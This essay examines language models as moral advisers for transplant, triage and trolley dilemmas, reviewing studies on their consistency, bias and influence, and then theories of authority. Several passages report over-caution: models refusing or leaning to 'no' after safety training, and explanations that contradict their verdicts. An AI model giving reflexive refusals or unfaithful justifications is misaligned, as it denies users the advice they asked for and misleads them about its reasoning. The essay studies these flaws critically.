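Six of the 20 people interviewed were unsure of their decisions, and some wanted to know more about the patients first. A survey that offers only "A" or "B" can't record that uncertainty, so Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's team added a coin toss to the choices on their website. They treat choosing it as a sign that a person sees no significant difference between the patients. But some people may choose it because they firmly believe a coin toss is the right way to decide, as Taurek did about saving one person or five.

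*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models would choose a coin toss as often as people do. The study put kidney cases from earlier research to nine models released in 2024 and 2025, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama. When a coin toss was available, the models chose it much less often than people did. Claude 3.5 Haiku came closest but was well below the human rate. Rewording the option as "both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

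The models also varied less than people when they had to pick a patient. Across 14 cases, about 17 per cent of human answers went against the majority. For eight of the models, which answered each case 60 times, the reported share ranged from 0.2 to 6 per cent. One could object that the 17 per cent reflects disagreement between people, and that a single person with firm views might be as predictable as a model. Dickerson and colleagues reply that hospitals would be asking one model repeatedly, so they should know whether its answers reflect the range of human opinion. I think their reply has more force in close calls, because if every hospital used the same model, the same sort of patient would lose every time, whereas different surgeons would make different choices.

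The models' priorities differed from people's too. Dickerson and colleagues gave them the 28 pairs from Freedman and colleagues' survey. All the models agreed with people on which two kinds of patient should rank highest and which two lowest, but many gave drinking more weight than age, while people tended to do the reverse. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of the patients' other traits. People were more flexible and might choose an older patient over a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer.

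Giving the same answer 60 times doesn't show that a model has a settled view. When the researchers put each question in a fresh conversation, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking first to putting age first, even though the patients were the same. Newer models may do better, but a hospital would have to test for this switch, because repeating a question in the same way won't reveal it.

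Extra training helped only partly. The researchers trained four smaller models on 30 answers from each of 132 people and tested them on 10 more from each. The best model's accuracy rose from 58 to 77 per cent, about the same as a simple decision tree trained on the same answers. When a coin toss was also an option, it rose from 45 to 66 per cent. The trained models started tossing coins, but over 60 per cent of their tosses came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had tossed.

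The original exchange program has a similar weakness. When two combinations give the same number of transplants, its choice depends on details of how the software searches. That choice is arbitrary, but unlike a lottery, it doesn't guarantee the two patients an equal chance. If the people running an exchange don't want to rank patients by age and drinking, they could at least have the program draw lots.

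### A second opinion at 3 a.m.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose a more modest use for models of moral judgement. A transplant surgeon told them about being woken at 3 a.m. because a kidney donor had died in a car crash. He had a few minutes to choose a recipient and no time to read the charts, and he presumably liked some of his patients more than others. Hospital ethics committees have more time, but their members may not read everything and can fall into groupthink.

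Suppose the surgeon had judged hundreds of pairs of patients when he was rested, and a program had learned from his answers. At 3 a.m. he picks a patient and then looks at the program's choice. If the two choices match, he can be more confident, and if they differ, he has a reason to think again or call a colleague. He still makes the decision, and he is checking it against his own earlier judgments.

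The program is also meant to correct his daytime answers. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg take this idea from Thurgood Marshall, the US Supreme Court justice, who argued that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Researchers could give some participants more information than others, measure how their choices change, and use the difference to predict what a better-informed person would choose. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit they haven't tested all of this.

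To illustrate such a check with invented numbers, suppose the tired surgeon picks the patient he would choose on careful reflection 70 per cent of the time, the program does so 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They are both right in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 per cent of cases and both wrong in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6 per cent. So when they agree, they are right 56 times out of 62, or about 90 per cent of the time. When they disagree, the program is right about 63 per cent of the time, which is reason for him to reconsider his choice but not enough for him to defer to the program.

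The benefit depends on the program's mistakes being independent of the surgeon's. Mistakes he makes because he is tired or likes a patient probably are, since the program learned from daytime answers about strangers. But if he is unfair to heavy drinkers even when rested, the program will have learned the same bias. Its answer will then match his, making him surer of a judgement he ought to doubt. Leaving drinking out of the data would help, but someone would first have to recognise the problem.

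The check is also limited because people sometimes change their answers. The program will be most reliable in easy cases, where even a tired surgeon is unlikely to go wrong. In close cases, it will have learned from answers that he might have reversed the next day. If he and the program disagree, it may also be because his views have changed for good reasons since he trained it, or because he ignores small differences that the formula counts. Dickerson and colleagues found that showing a general-purpose language model a few of a person's own answers wasn't enough to recover that person's preferences.

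People also might not treat the program only as a check. Most of the 20 people interviewed wanted significant human oversight of any AI in kidney allocation, and several said that a person should make the final decision. But one liked the idea of following the computer's decision and not having to feel guilty. A surgeon who felt that way would be letting the program decide instead of using it to check his own judgement.

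This defence of the method doesn't apply to the exchange program. No surgeon can look at a large pool and say which combination of cycles he would have picked, so nobody would be checking the survey's priorities against their own judgement. But people can still examine the rules before an exchange adopts a program. Its staff could show patients and doctors the case of X and the cycle of three and ask whether they accept the result.

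A small change in what the program displays might help the surgeon more than a better formula. Dickerson and colleagues suggest that systems report several plausible recommendations and how often each comes up. If a surgeon's own answers to similar cases split 55 to 45, the program could show him that split instead of naming a patient. He would then know the choice was close by his own standards, and could call a colleague or toss a coin.

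## Language models and the people who follow their answers

Unlike a surgeon who checks his choice against a program trained on his own answers, someone who asks a chatbot the same question doesn't know whose judgement they are consulting. Nobody gave the chatbot a list of patients or a set of weights for a case like Foot's drug, yet it will usually say who should get the drug and give reasons.

### Why a chatbot has a verdict to give

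A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of writing, including philosophy textbooks, newspaper columns and online arguments about trolleys. If a user describes a runaway trolley and asks what to do, an answer with reasons is a likely continuation. But some of the people who wrote the training text agree with Parfit and others with Taurek, so at this stage the answer can easily match either view.

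The developers then train the model to give a certain kind of answer. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and the developers adjust the model to make the preferred kind more likely. This is preference learning again, except that people choose between answers instead of patients. In another method, the developers write down principles and have a model judge answers by them. Madur (2026) writes in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* that Anthropic trained its Claude models with both methods. Madur suspects that differences in training explain some of the differences between companies' models, but didn't test this.

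Neither method requires anyone to decide what the model should say about whether to save one person or five. People may rate thousands of answers about medicine and honesty without ever seeing that question. Unlike a program with written weights, a language model has no figure that a patient's family could look up and object to.

### The switch, the loop and the footbridge

In a comparison from May 2026, Madur put 100 moral dilemmas to five models. Each model answered every question three times in its ordinary mode and three times with extended reasoning, a setting in which it works through intermediate steps before answering. These were the majority answers to three of Thomson's cases in the ordinary mode:

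| Is it permissible to… | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| turn the trolley onto a side track with one person on it? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| turn it onto a track that loops back, so that one person's body stops it? | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| push a stranger off a footbridge to stop it? | No | No | Yes | No | No |

Claude and GPT-5.5 accepted the switch and rejected the other two, which fits the common view that it is wrong to use a person as a means of saving others. Gemini accepted all three and explained its footbridge answer by saying that the moral value of an action depends on its outcome.

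DeepSeek and Qwen are harder to make sense of. Both rejected pushing the stranger off the footbridge, saying that it treats him merely as a means, and DeepSeek added that this is wrong "regardless of the consequences". But both accepted diverting the trolley in the loop case, where it also stops only because it hits somebody. Thomson saw that case as a reason to doubt the rule about means that both models cited.

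Extended reasoning changed few verdicts. Claude and Gemini each reversed their majority answer on one dilemma, GPT-5.5 on six, DeepSeek on eight and Qwen on nine. Madur also had the models name the ethical theory they were applying, and that label changed for 9 to 19 per cent of the dilemmas. Reasoning therefore altered the stated justification more often than the answer, which casts some doubt on the idea that the justification produces the answer.

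All five models agreed on 79 of the dilemmas in the ordinary mode. On most of the other 21, one model disagreed with the other four. Extended reasoning brought the models somewhat closer to agreement on those 21, but on four of the 79 it led one model to disagree with the rest. These are small samples, and Madur alone wrote the dilemmas. The amount of extended reasoning also varied widely, from an average of 33 tokens (words or pieces of words) for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen.

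Other research suggests that most models are reluctant to approve of harming someone directly. In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) tested ten smaller models on 90 dilemmas and found that nine put avoiding direct harm ahead of reducing total harm. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) reports that people were more willing than ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet to sacrifice someone in footbridge cases. On this evidence, most models would probably divide Foot's drug among the five and refuse to make the serum, as most people would.

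### When the wording decides

Small changes to a question can reverse these answers. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, and most of them also leaned towards answering "no". 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* lists the models as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5. It gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model may say no when asked whether to leave the call and help, and also say no when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping.

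A doctor with Foot's drug could likewise get a "no" from the model both when she asks whether to give the drug to the five and when she asks whether to keep it for the one. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, people share the bias towards inaction but not the one towards "no". Cheung and her colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 and traced both biases to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Perhaps the people rating answers preferred cautious ones, and the model learned to sound cautious whatever the question.

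Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as slight as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier claims about the moral judgements of language models cannot be upheld.

One later claim ran into the same trouble. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers to the trolley and footbridge cases than GPT-4o, which doesn't use extended reasoning. Their prompt named the trolley problem without describing it and asked, "Should I pull the lever?" Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, tried that prompt and three variations on GPT-4o, 100 times each:

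| Version of the question | GPT-4o says yes to the switch | GPT-4o says yes to the footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 0% |
| "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No" | 14% | 0% |
| Full description of the case | 100% | 0% |
| "Is it morally permissible…?" | 99% | 0% |

Most of GPT-4o's responses to the original question about the switch were refusals or noncommittal answers, and few were "no". Himmelreich thinks the request for personal advice triggered the model's safety training. "Should I?" and "is it permissible?" are different questions, since an act can be permissible without being what one should do. But the full description changed the answer just as much, even though it kept the wording "should I?".

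Part of the original finding held up. When the prompt described the footbridge, OpenAI's reasoning models approved of pushing in some of their answers (71 per cent for o3-mini and 43 per cent for o3), while GPT-4o never did. But GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't use extended reasoning either, approved in 92 per cent of its answers to the question about permissibility. It may just favour the word "yes", since it also answered "yes" to the switch case when Himmelreich swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no".

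The answers also varied by date. On 5 March 2026, the same version of GPT-4o answered yes to the original question about the switch 30 per cent of the time. Nine days later, the figure was 14 per cent. Himmelreich suspects OpenAI changed its safety filters but couldn't confirm it.

### Separating the verdict from the word

A model that answers "no" to "Do you approve? Yes or no." may be rejecting the sacrifice, favouring the word "no", or favouring whichever option comes last. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these explanations by varying whether the question asked about approval or opposition, reversing the order of the options, and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. The experiment collected 1.35 million answers from ten models on 20 dilemmas.

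Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had the largest gap. With "yes" printed first, it supported the option that served the greater good about 91 percentage points less often when that meant saying "yes" than when it meant saying "no". Almost all of this gap came from the answer word and its position. GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no gap, so it would pass the usual test of asking the question both ways. But with neutral labels, it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, whether that was approving or opposing.

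Huang also found that these biases were strongest when a model's own ratings of the two options were nearly equal, and faded when it rated one clearly higher. When models could answer in their own words, they committed to a course of action 97.5 per cent of the time. Two other models read the replies to record what each had decided, and agreed on 99.3 per cent of them. The decisions also matched the ratings fairly well. Many models therefore have stable leanings on these dilemmas, but a single yes-or-no question is a poor way to find them.

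This result is useful for predicting what a model will recommend, but a doctor deciding what to do still needs to know whether that stable leaning is a good one.

### Scoring models against the public

Some researchers assess a model's choices by comparing them with the public's. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 dilemmas like those in the Moral Machine. The models' choices broadly matched the public's preference for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but tended to show it more strongly.

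Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to 75 configurations, some of which were the same model with and without extended reasoning. For each one, the study measured how strongly nine factors, such as age and the number of people, affected its choices. If *m*₁ to *m*₉ are those nine effects and *h*₁ to *h*₉ are the averages for human users, the model's distance from the public is

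*D* = √((*m*₁ − *h*₁)² + (*m*₂ − *h*₂)² + … + (*m*₉ − *h*₉)²).

Larger models were closer to the public. On average, the distance *D* was proportional to *S*^−0.1, where *S* is the number of adjustable values in the model. A model ten times as large was therefore about 21 per cent closer, and halving the distance would require a model about 1,000 times as large. Size explained only about half of the variation. Models with extended reasoning were also closer, especially among the smaller models.

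Takemoto calls this an improvement in moral judgement and writes that for such questions "correctness is defined by alignment with human preferences". But the distance measures only how closely a model resembles a particular group of people, whose average answers include a strong preference for sparing the young, with an effect of 0.49. A model that followed German law and ignored age would be at least 0.49 away from the human averages, even if it matched the other eight exactly. It could get closer by sacrificing pensioners or by favouring executives over homeless people.

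In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared models with a different crowd, the visitors to a website of absurd trolley problems. They gave 14 models 27 of the site's scenarios. Every model would pull the lever to save five people even though one other would die, as would 73 per cent of about 15 million voters. But even the models that came closest to the public matched its majority in only 59 per cent of the scenarios. That figure makes the disagreement look worse than it is, because some of the votes were nearly tied and the scenarios involved things like lobsters, bribes and the *Mona Lisa*.

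In the article's table of votes, 38 per cent of people would divert the trolley onto themselves to save five others. (The text gives 82 per cent, apparently by mistake.) Every model's answer was to pull the lever. Thomson thought a bystander is allowed to decline this sacrifice, and most voters did. The models' answer is more generous, but a model has no life to lose, so its answer is a poor guide to what we can ask of a person.

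Ding and colleagues also told the models to reason as experts guided by a particular outlook. Averaged over all the scenarios, the models pulled the lever 82 per cent of the time when guided by utilitarianism and 31 per cent of the time when guided by loyalty to family. A company that builds a medical adviser on such a model can add an instruction like this without showing it to the doctor, who may then not know whose moral outlook the advice reflects.

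The language of the question can also affect the answer. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024), Jin and colleagues put dilemmas based on the Moral Machine to 19 models in more than 100 languages. How closely a model matched human judgements varied considerably between languages. Ding and colleagues point out that translation errors may have affected these results. That is a fair criticism of the experiment, but a user could get worse advice from either a clumsy translation or a different moral leaning.

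### How many lives for one

A model's choices can also imply that some people's lives count for more than others'. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between many pairs of outcomes, then fitted a score to each outcome to explain the choices. If saving ten people from one country gets the same score as saving one person from another, the implied exchange rate is ten to one. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

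An exchange rate combines how much the model favours one nationality with how much it responds to the number of people, so this number may be less alarming than it appears. In an invented example, saving *n* people scores *c* × log₁₀(*n*), plus a bonus of 0.2 if they are Japanese. If *c* is 0.2, ten Americans score 0.2, the same as one Japanese person, so the rate is ten to one. If *c* is 2, the rate falls to about 1.3 to one, though the bonus hasn't changed.

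A large exchange rate may therefore come from a slight preference in a model that barely responds to the number of lives at stake. That insensitivity is still a defect, because a triage adviser that treats ten deaths as little worse than one is dangerous even if it ignores nationality. But the remedy is different from the one for a model that places a low value on American lives.

The questions also forced a choice, leaving no way to answer that nationality shouldn't count. Bigman and Gray made the same objection to the Moral Machine. The ten-to-one ratio doesn't show how GPT-4o would allocate ventilators if a hospital asked it to, but it is a reason to test the model on real patient records with only the nationality changed.

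### Following a triage rule

In disaster medicine, a rule already says whom to treat first. Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald (2025), in *Medical triage as an AI ethics benchmark*, tested whether models could apply it. They took 87 patient descriptions, with official answers, from training materials for START, an American triage system, and its version for children. Rescuers using START put each patient into one of four groups:

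- minor injuries;
- serious injuries that can wait for several hours;
- life-threatening injuries that need immediate treatment;
- patients who have died or are unlikely to survive, who get palliative care while the main effort goes to others.

The researchers tested six models that are now old, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3 Opus. All except Mistral consistently scored above the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. Telling a model to reason as a utilitarian or a deontologist (someone who thinks in terms of duties) either made no difference or lowered its score. The utilitarian prompt significantly lowered the scores of GPT-3.5, Mixtral and GPT-4, which is odd because triage is close to utilitarianism in spirit. This is probably because the questions test knowledge of START's categories, and a reminder about moral theory distracts from them.

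The commercial models tended to put patients into groups that get more resources than they need, while the two open models, Mistral and Mixtral, tended to put them into groups that get too few. Kirch and colleagues consider giving too little care the more serious error, which seems right for one patient in a well-equipped hospital. In a disaster, though, giving one patient too much care can leave too little for others. A surgeon who spends an hour on someone who could have waited may lose two people who needed surgery right away.

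A perfect score would show that a model can apply START, but not that START is right to withhold major efforts from a dying patient so that others can live. START's designers made that decision, and the benchmark treats their answers as correct by definition. Kirch and colleagues say that they chose START because medical professionals use it, not because it is perfect, and they cite a review of twenty triage systems that found none superior. They also say that their results don't support using these models for real triage.

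The ability to apply a rule is still valuable, because a hospital with its own policy needs a model that follows that policy rather than the leanings it picked up in training. Singh and colleagues tested this by giving their ten models explicit priorities, for instance to reduce harm to humans first, then to animals, then to robots. All the models changed their behaviour, but several didn't follow the order reliably. The models did better with absolute rules, such as never harming a person directly, than with instructions to compare totals. A hospital that wants to save as many patients as possible would need a model that can compare totals.

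### Whether a model's verdict is correct

A doctor might have more confidence in a model that answered consistently, agreed with most people and argued well. But consistency alone is weak evidence that the answers are right, since a program that always saves the five is perfectly consistent, and so is one that always tosses Taurek's coin. Inconsistency is more informative. If rewording the question changes a model's answer about whether the doctor should treat the five, at least one of its answers is wrong, though the test can't show which.

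If a model agrees with the public, its verdict is only as good as the public's reasons, which the Moral Machine never collected. Models built by different companies may agree without providing independent reasons to believe a verdict, because their training text probably overlaps a great deal, and Madur warns that they may have memorised the standard answer to the switch case.

However, a reader can check an argument without trusting its source. Thomson's later argument against turning the trolley is as good in a chatbot's reply as in her article. But the argument a model presents may have little to do with how it reached its verdict. When Ding and colleagues told models to follow deontology, the explanation contradicted the answer 14 per cent of the time. A model may also argue fluently for the other side if asked.

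The doctor should judge the argument on its merits and look for the best reply to it. If it still convinces her, she has a reason to treat the five that doesn't depend on the model's recommendation. If she lacks the time or patience to do this, she is relying on the model rather than the argument, even if the argument is good.

### Persuaded by reasons or by a machine

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl had people read ChatGPT's advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT had argued for the sacrifice on some occasions and against it on others, and people's judgements moved towards the advice they read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. They also underestimated how much it influenced them.

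Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, compared this kind of influence with pressure from other people. They adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people went along with a group that unanimously gave a wrong answer. The study involved 165 people in Russia, including a control group, and 18 trolley-style dilemmas. One group heard scripted answers from six actors on a video call, another heard them from a robotic voice they believed was an AI, and a third heard the same voice add a sentence or two of moral reasoning. In 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answers went against what most people would say.

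A lower score on the researchers' index means more conformity. The average was 1.12 with the actors, 1.56 with the AI that gave no reasons and 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons. The difference between the actors and the AI with reasons was not statistically significant. Participants also wrote down their answers privately. In the group with actors, 56 per cent of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with only 2.6 per cent in the group with the AI that gave reasons. People seem to have given in to the actors for the sake of appearances, while the AI's reasons also changed their private answers.

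The contrast is striking, but the article has problems. It says that the scripted answers opposed sacrifice, then concludes that the AI pushed people towards utilitarian decisions. It also describes the index as a distance from the control group's answers, in which case a low score should mean less conformity. The effect sizes are therefore hard to trust until someone repeats the experiment.

The study also had no group that heard the same reasons from a person, so we can't tell whether the machine or the argument persuaded people. Being persuaded by the argument isn't obviously a failing, since moral discussion is supposed to change minds by giving reasons. The interviews suggest that both happened. One participant had thought an act plainly wrong but reconsidered when the AI pointed out that everyone involved had been in the same position. Another considered the AI more knowledgeable about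 morality because the basic principles were built into it, which is closer to accepting an expert's word.

Participants who heard no reasons were often dismissive. One called the AI "a soulless machine" that calculates how many people to save, and others thought its developers hadn't finished training it. Hiding a program's reasons could make hospital staff depend on it less, but it would also take away their best means of spotting a bad recommendation.

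### Why people distrust advisers who count lives

In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* (2025), Myers and Everett, two psychologists at the University of Kent, reported four studies with 2,604 participants. Participants said they trusted artificial moral advisers less than human ones. They also said they trusted advisers who gave utilitarian advice, human or artificial, less than those who didn't. Even when participants agreed with an AI's advice, they expected to disagree with the AI in future more than they would with a human adviser.

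These findings are compatible with the experiments on influence. Someone can report little trust in chatbots and still be swayed by a particular argument from one, especially if she doesn't notice its influence. So asking staff whether they trust a program is a bad way to find out whether they follow its answers.

The distrust isn't evidence against the advice either. Most people would save the five in the drug case, yet they may be wary of an adviser who reaches that answer by counting, perhaps because the same adviser might one day let them die to save a larger group. A patient in David's position has an understandable reason to prefer a doctor who feels bound by duties to individuals. But that reason concerns what the doctor might do in other cases, and it doesn't settle whether she should save the five in this one.

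People are more comfortable with an AI that enforces moral rules than with one that makes moral decisions. In one experiment in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 302 participants each considered an AI in one of these roles. Their average preference for AI was 46.9 when it enforced the rules and 34.5 when it made the decision. In the first group, 35 per cent explained their answer by mentioning that an AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18 per cent in the second. Participants also said that moral decisions are emotional, subjective and complex, and therefore need humans.

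This division of labour is sensible up to a point. A program can check impartially whether a transplant centre offered a liver to the top-ranked patient, but that doesn't make the ranking fair. People can also approve of using the program to enforce the rules without approving of the rules themselves.

### What acceptance can tell a hospital

Suppose a hospital tries out a chatbot for triage and finds that doctors follow its advice in nine cases out of ten. The hospital then knows that the program will affect who gets treated, that doctors will probably repeat a mistake the program makes everywhere, and that their formal power to overrule it doesn't guarantee much independent judgement.

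A hospital can't conclude that a program's advice is good just because doctors follow it. In Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl's experiment, people were more likely to accept sacrificing one person to save several when ChatGPT recommended it, and less likely when ChatGPT opposed it. At most one of those recommendations can be correct, so people's willingness to follow a chatbot doesn't make its verdict right. If the hospital wants to use agreement as evidence, it should ask doctors for their own decision before showing them the program's, and then ask those who change their minds why they did.

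High acceptance doesn't entitle the hospital to use the program either. The doctors who follow it won't be the ones who go without a ventilator, and a patient who was never told about the program can't have accepted it. Even patients who say they approve may not know that a company instructed the model to adopt a particular outlook, or that the answer might have been different if the doctor had asked whether to withhold the ventilator instead of whether to provide it.

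## What would give a machine's verdict authority

Suppose the hospital had proof that the program's verdicts are correct, which would be better than its doctors merely being willing to follow them. If the program recommended giving Foot's drug to the five, the moral reasons would support doing so. It may seem that David, the single patient, would then have no complaint left and that everyone should do as the program recommends.

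### Why being right doesn't make anyone the boss

The American philosopher David Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, calls this step the expert/boss fallacy. Bleeding Heart Libertarians, a philosophy blog, breaks the usual case for rule by experts into three claims:

1. At least some political questions have correct answers.
2. Some people know more of these answers than others.
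3. Their greater knowledge justifies giving them authority over the rest.

Estlund accepts the first two and rejects the third. As he puts it, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

His reason is that we can't expect citizens to accept experts' knowledge as a justification for enforcing the experts' decisions if they could reasonably doubt that knowledge. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, he points out that reasonable citizens could doubt whether economists or college graduates make better decisions. He thinks this possibility alone is enough to block the argument for giving those groups more authority. On this view, David doesn't need to show that the program is wrong, only that a reasonable person could doubt its moral expertise, as anyone who finds Taurek persuasive would.

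In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund says that there can be legitimate bosses, but not "because I know best". He holds that a claim to expertise has to be generally acceptable before it can justify power. Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" sounds a lot better than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's condition comes close to a circular defense of democracy.

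Caplan has a point, especially from David's position. If the six patients voted on who should get the drug, the five would win, and David could fairly ask what makes them boss. But in Estlund's theory, a procedure has authority if people can generally accept it and it does better than chance at finding the right answer. He doesn't rely on numbers or on fairness alone, since a coin toss is as fair as an election.

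Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* discusses a different reply, from the philosopher Jason Brennan. He grants that expertise isn't sufficient for power, but argues that incompetence is a good reason to deny people power. If a tired surgeon chooses badly at 3 a.m., the hospital may have reason to take the choice away from him. But that doesn't settle who should choose instead, and a rested colleague is as much a candidate as a program.

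### Whether better results can justify power

Richard Arneson, an American philosopher, thinks power is justified by its results. According to a summary of his *Democracy is not intrinsically just*, he would choose between democracy and autocracy by which produces better results. *An argument against a basic right to democratic say* identifies the underlying principle, that a right to significant power over other people's lives needs an instrumental justification. Even a vote gives someone a little of that power. By the same reasoning, consulting patients about a liver score matters only if it leads to a better score or some other benefit.

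This is persuasive in an ordinary emergency. A nurse who stops at a road accident can order bystanders about without anyone electing her, because people are more likely to live if they listen. (Estlund can agree, since no reasonable bystander doubts that she knows more about bleeding than they do.)

It is harder to apply to Foot's drug because the two sides disagree about which result is best. Someone who judges programs by the number of survivors has already sided with Parfit. A follower of Taurek could instead judge them by whether each patient had an equal chance, and would then give a low mark to a program that always saves the five.

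Instrumentalists can also have good reasons to share power. Arneson thinks the evidence favours democracy, though it might have turned out otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives John Stuart Mill's argument that rulers have to consider more people's interests when more people share power. The argument applies to organ allocation too, since people with liver cancer have more reason than anyone to notice that a score ranks them oddly.

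*Estlund on Epistocracy*, by Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, adds that a decision procedure can affect which options are available, so a mediocre choice from good options may be better than the best choice from poor ones. A program that always chooses correctly between saving one patient and saving five might still do worse than a fallible committee that phones another hospital and finds a second dose.

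### Raz's test, applied to each person separately

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered a more specific account of what gives someone authority. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that a directive normally binds a person if she is likely to comply better with the reasons she already has by following it than by working out for herself what to do. She should then let it replace her own weighing of those reasons, instead of treating it as one more reason to weigh. Raz later made explicit a second condition, that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for oneself. Even a matchmaker with excellent judgement can't order people to marry, because it is more important that they choose for themselves.

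On this account, a directive can bind one person and not another. In Raz's example, government rules on drug safety that bind nearly everyone else may not bind an expert pharmacologist.

The doctor with Foot's drug has duties to all six patients. If the program's verdict about those duties is more reliable than her own, it can bind her. Raz's second condition also seems to hold, because the lives at stake matter more than her deciding for herself.

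David, by contrast, has a strong reason to stay alive, and a verdict that he should go without the drug doesn't help him act on that reason. Whether the verdict binds him depends on his other reasons. If he owns the drug, even Parfit allows him to put himself first, so an order to hand it over would require more of him than his reasons do. The order would probably also fail the second condition, since a person should decide for himself whether to give up his life for strangers.

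If the hospital owns the drug, a patient who is denied it plausibly has a duty not to seize it. People are bad judges in their own case, so an impartial program might help him recognize that duty and follow it. The verdict could then oblige him to let the doctor carry the drug past his bed, but he wouldn't have to agree with the doctor or stop arguing.

In the serum case, he wouldn't even have to lie still. Thomas Hobbes, who believed in very strong government, thought a condemned man could resist his executioners.

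### A record that nobody can mark

The doctor still needs a reason to believe that the program judges better than she does. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, describes the usual "track-record argument", which he credits to Raz and the philosopher Linda Zagzebski. According to this argument, a person does best to adopt outright the view of an authority that reliably outperforms her, because mixing in her own judgement tends to make her less accurate.

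Suppose a doctor and a program each predict which of two patients will live longer. The doctor is right 70 per cent of the time, the program is right 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right in 0.7 × 0.9 = 63 per cent of cases, and they disagree in 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 34 per cent. If the doctor follows her own view in a random half of the disagreements, her accuracy is 63 + 17 = 80 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if she always follows the program.

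The figures of 70 and 90 come from checking predictions against what happened to the patients. Nobody can check a moral verdict that way, and the comparison between votes and guesses about an ox had the same problem. If the doctor grades the program's past verdicts against her own moral views, she learns how often it agrees with her. That gives her no reason to prefer its judgement when they disagree.

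Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* (2016) makes a related argument about rule by experts. An expert's directives are supposed to help people who have difficulty judging the reasons themselves. If people find it just as hard to identify reliably what the directives require, they gain nothing by obeying. Even when people do have reason to follow experts, they may have reason to follow different ones, in which case no expert has authority over everybody. Hospitals could likewise end up following different programs, with some choosing one that saves the greater number, as Parfit would, and others choosing one that tosses a coin, as Taurek would.

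What could count as a moral track record depends on what makes a moral verdict correct. Philosophers also disagree about this, and the main views have very different implications for testing a program.

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. If they are right, a program could in principle have a record of getting moral questions right, but we could check that record only on questions we are already sure about. For example, we could train a model only on texts from before 1750 and ask it about slavery. If it condemned slavery when most of its sources didn't, that would be impressive. But it would be weaker evidence that the model is right about Foot's drug, because slave owners profited from their mistake, while philosophers who disagree about the drug mostly have nothing to gain from their answers.

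Constructivists think that a correct verdict is one that people would reach, or couldn't reasonably reject, under suitable conditions. Scanlon's contractualism is often classed as constructivist. Researchers could build a track record for a program by having it predict the conclusions of 200 well-informed citizens' juries and then holding the juries. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's program, which predicts what better-informed people would choose, could take that test. But real juries have biases that ideal ones wouldn't, so a mismatch might be the jury's error rather than the program's. For constructivists who care about the agreement itself, even a correct prediction isn't enough, because predicting an agreement doesn't mean that people have reached it.

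Relativists think moral claims are correct only relative to the standards of a society or a person. This makes the record easiest to compile, since a good survey could supply most of the evidence. Someone would still have to decide whose standards count in a city where people's standards differ. In a slave-owning society, a program with a perfect record by this measure would have classified slavery as acceptable. And if David doesn't share the local standards, it is hard to see why a correct report of them should make him comply.

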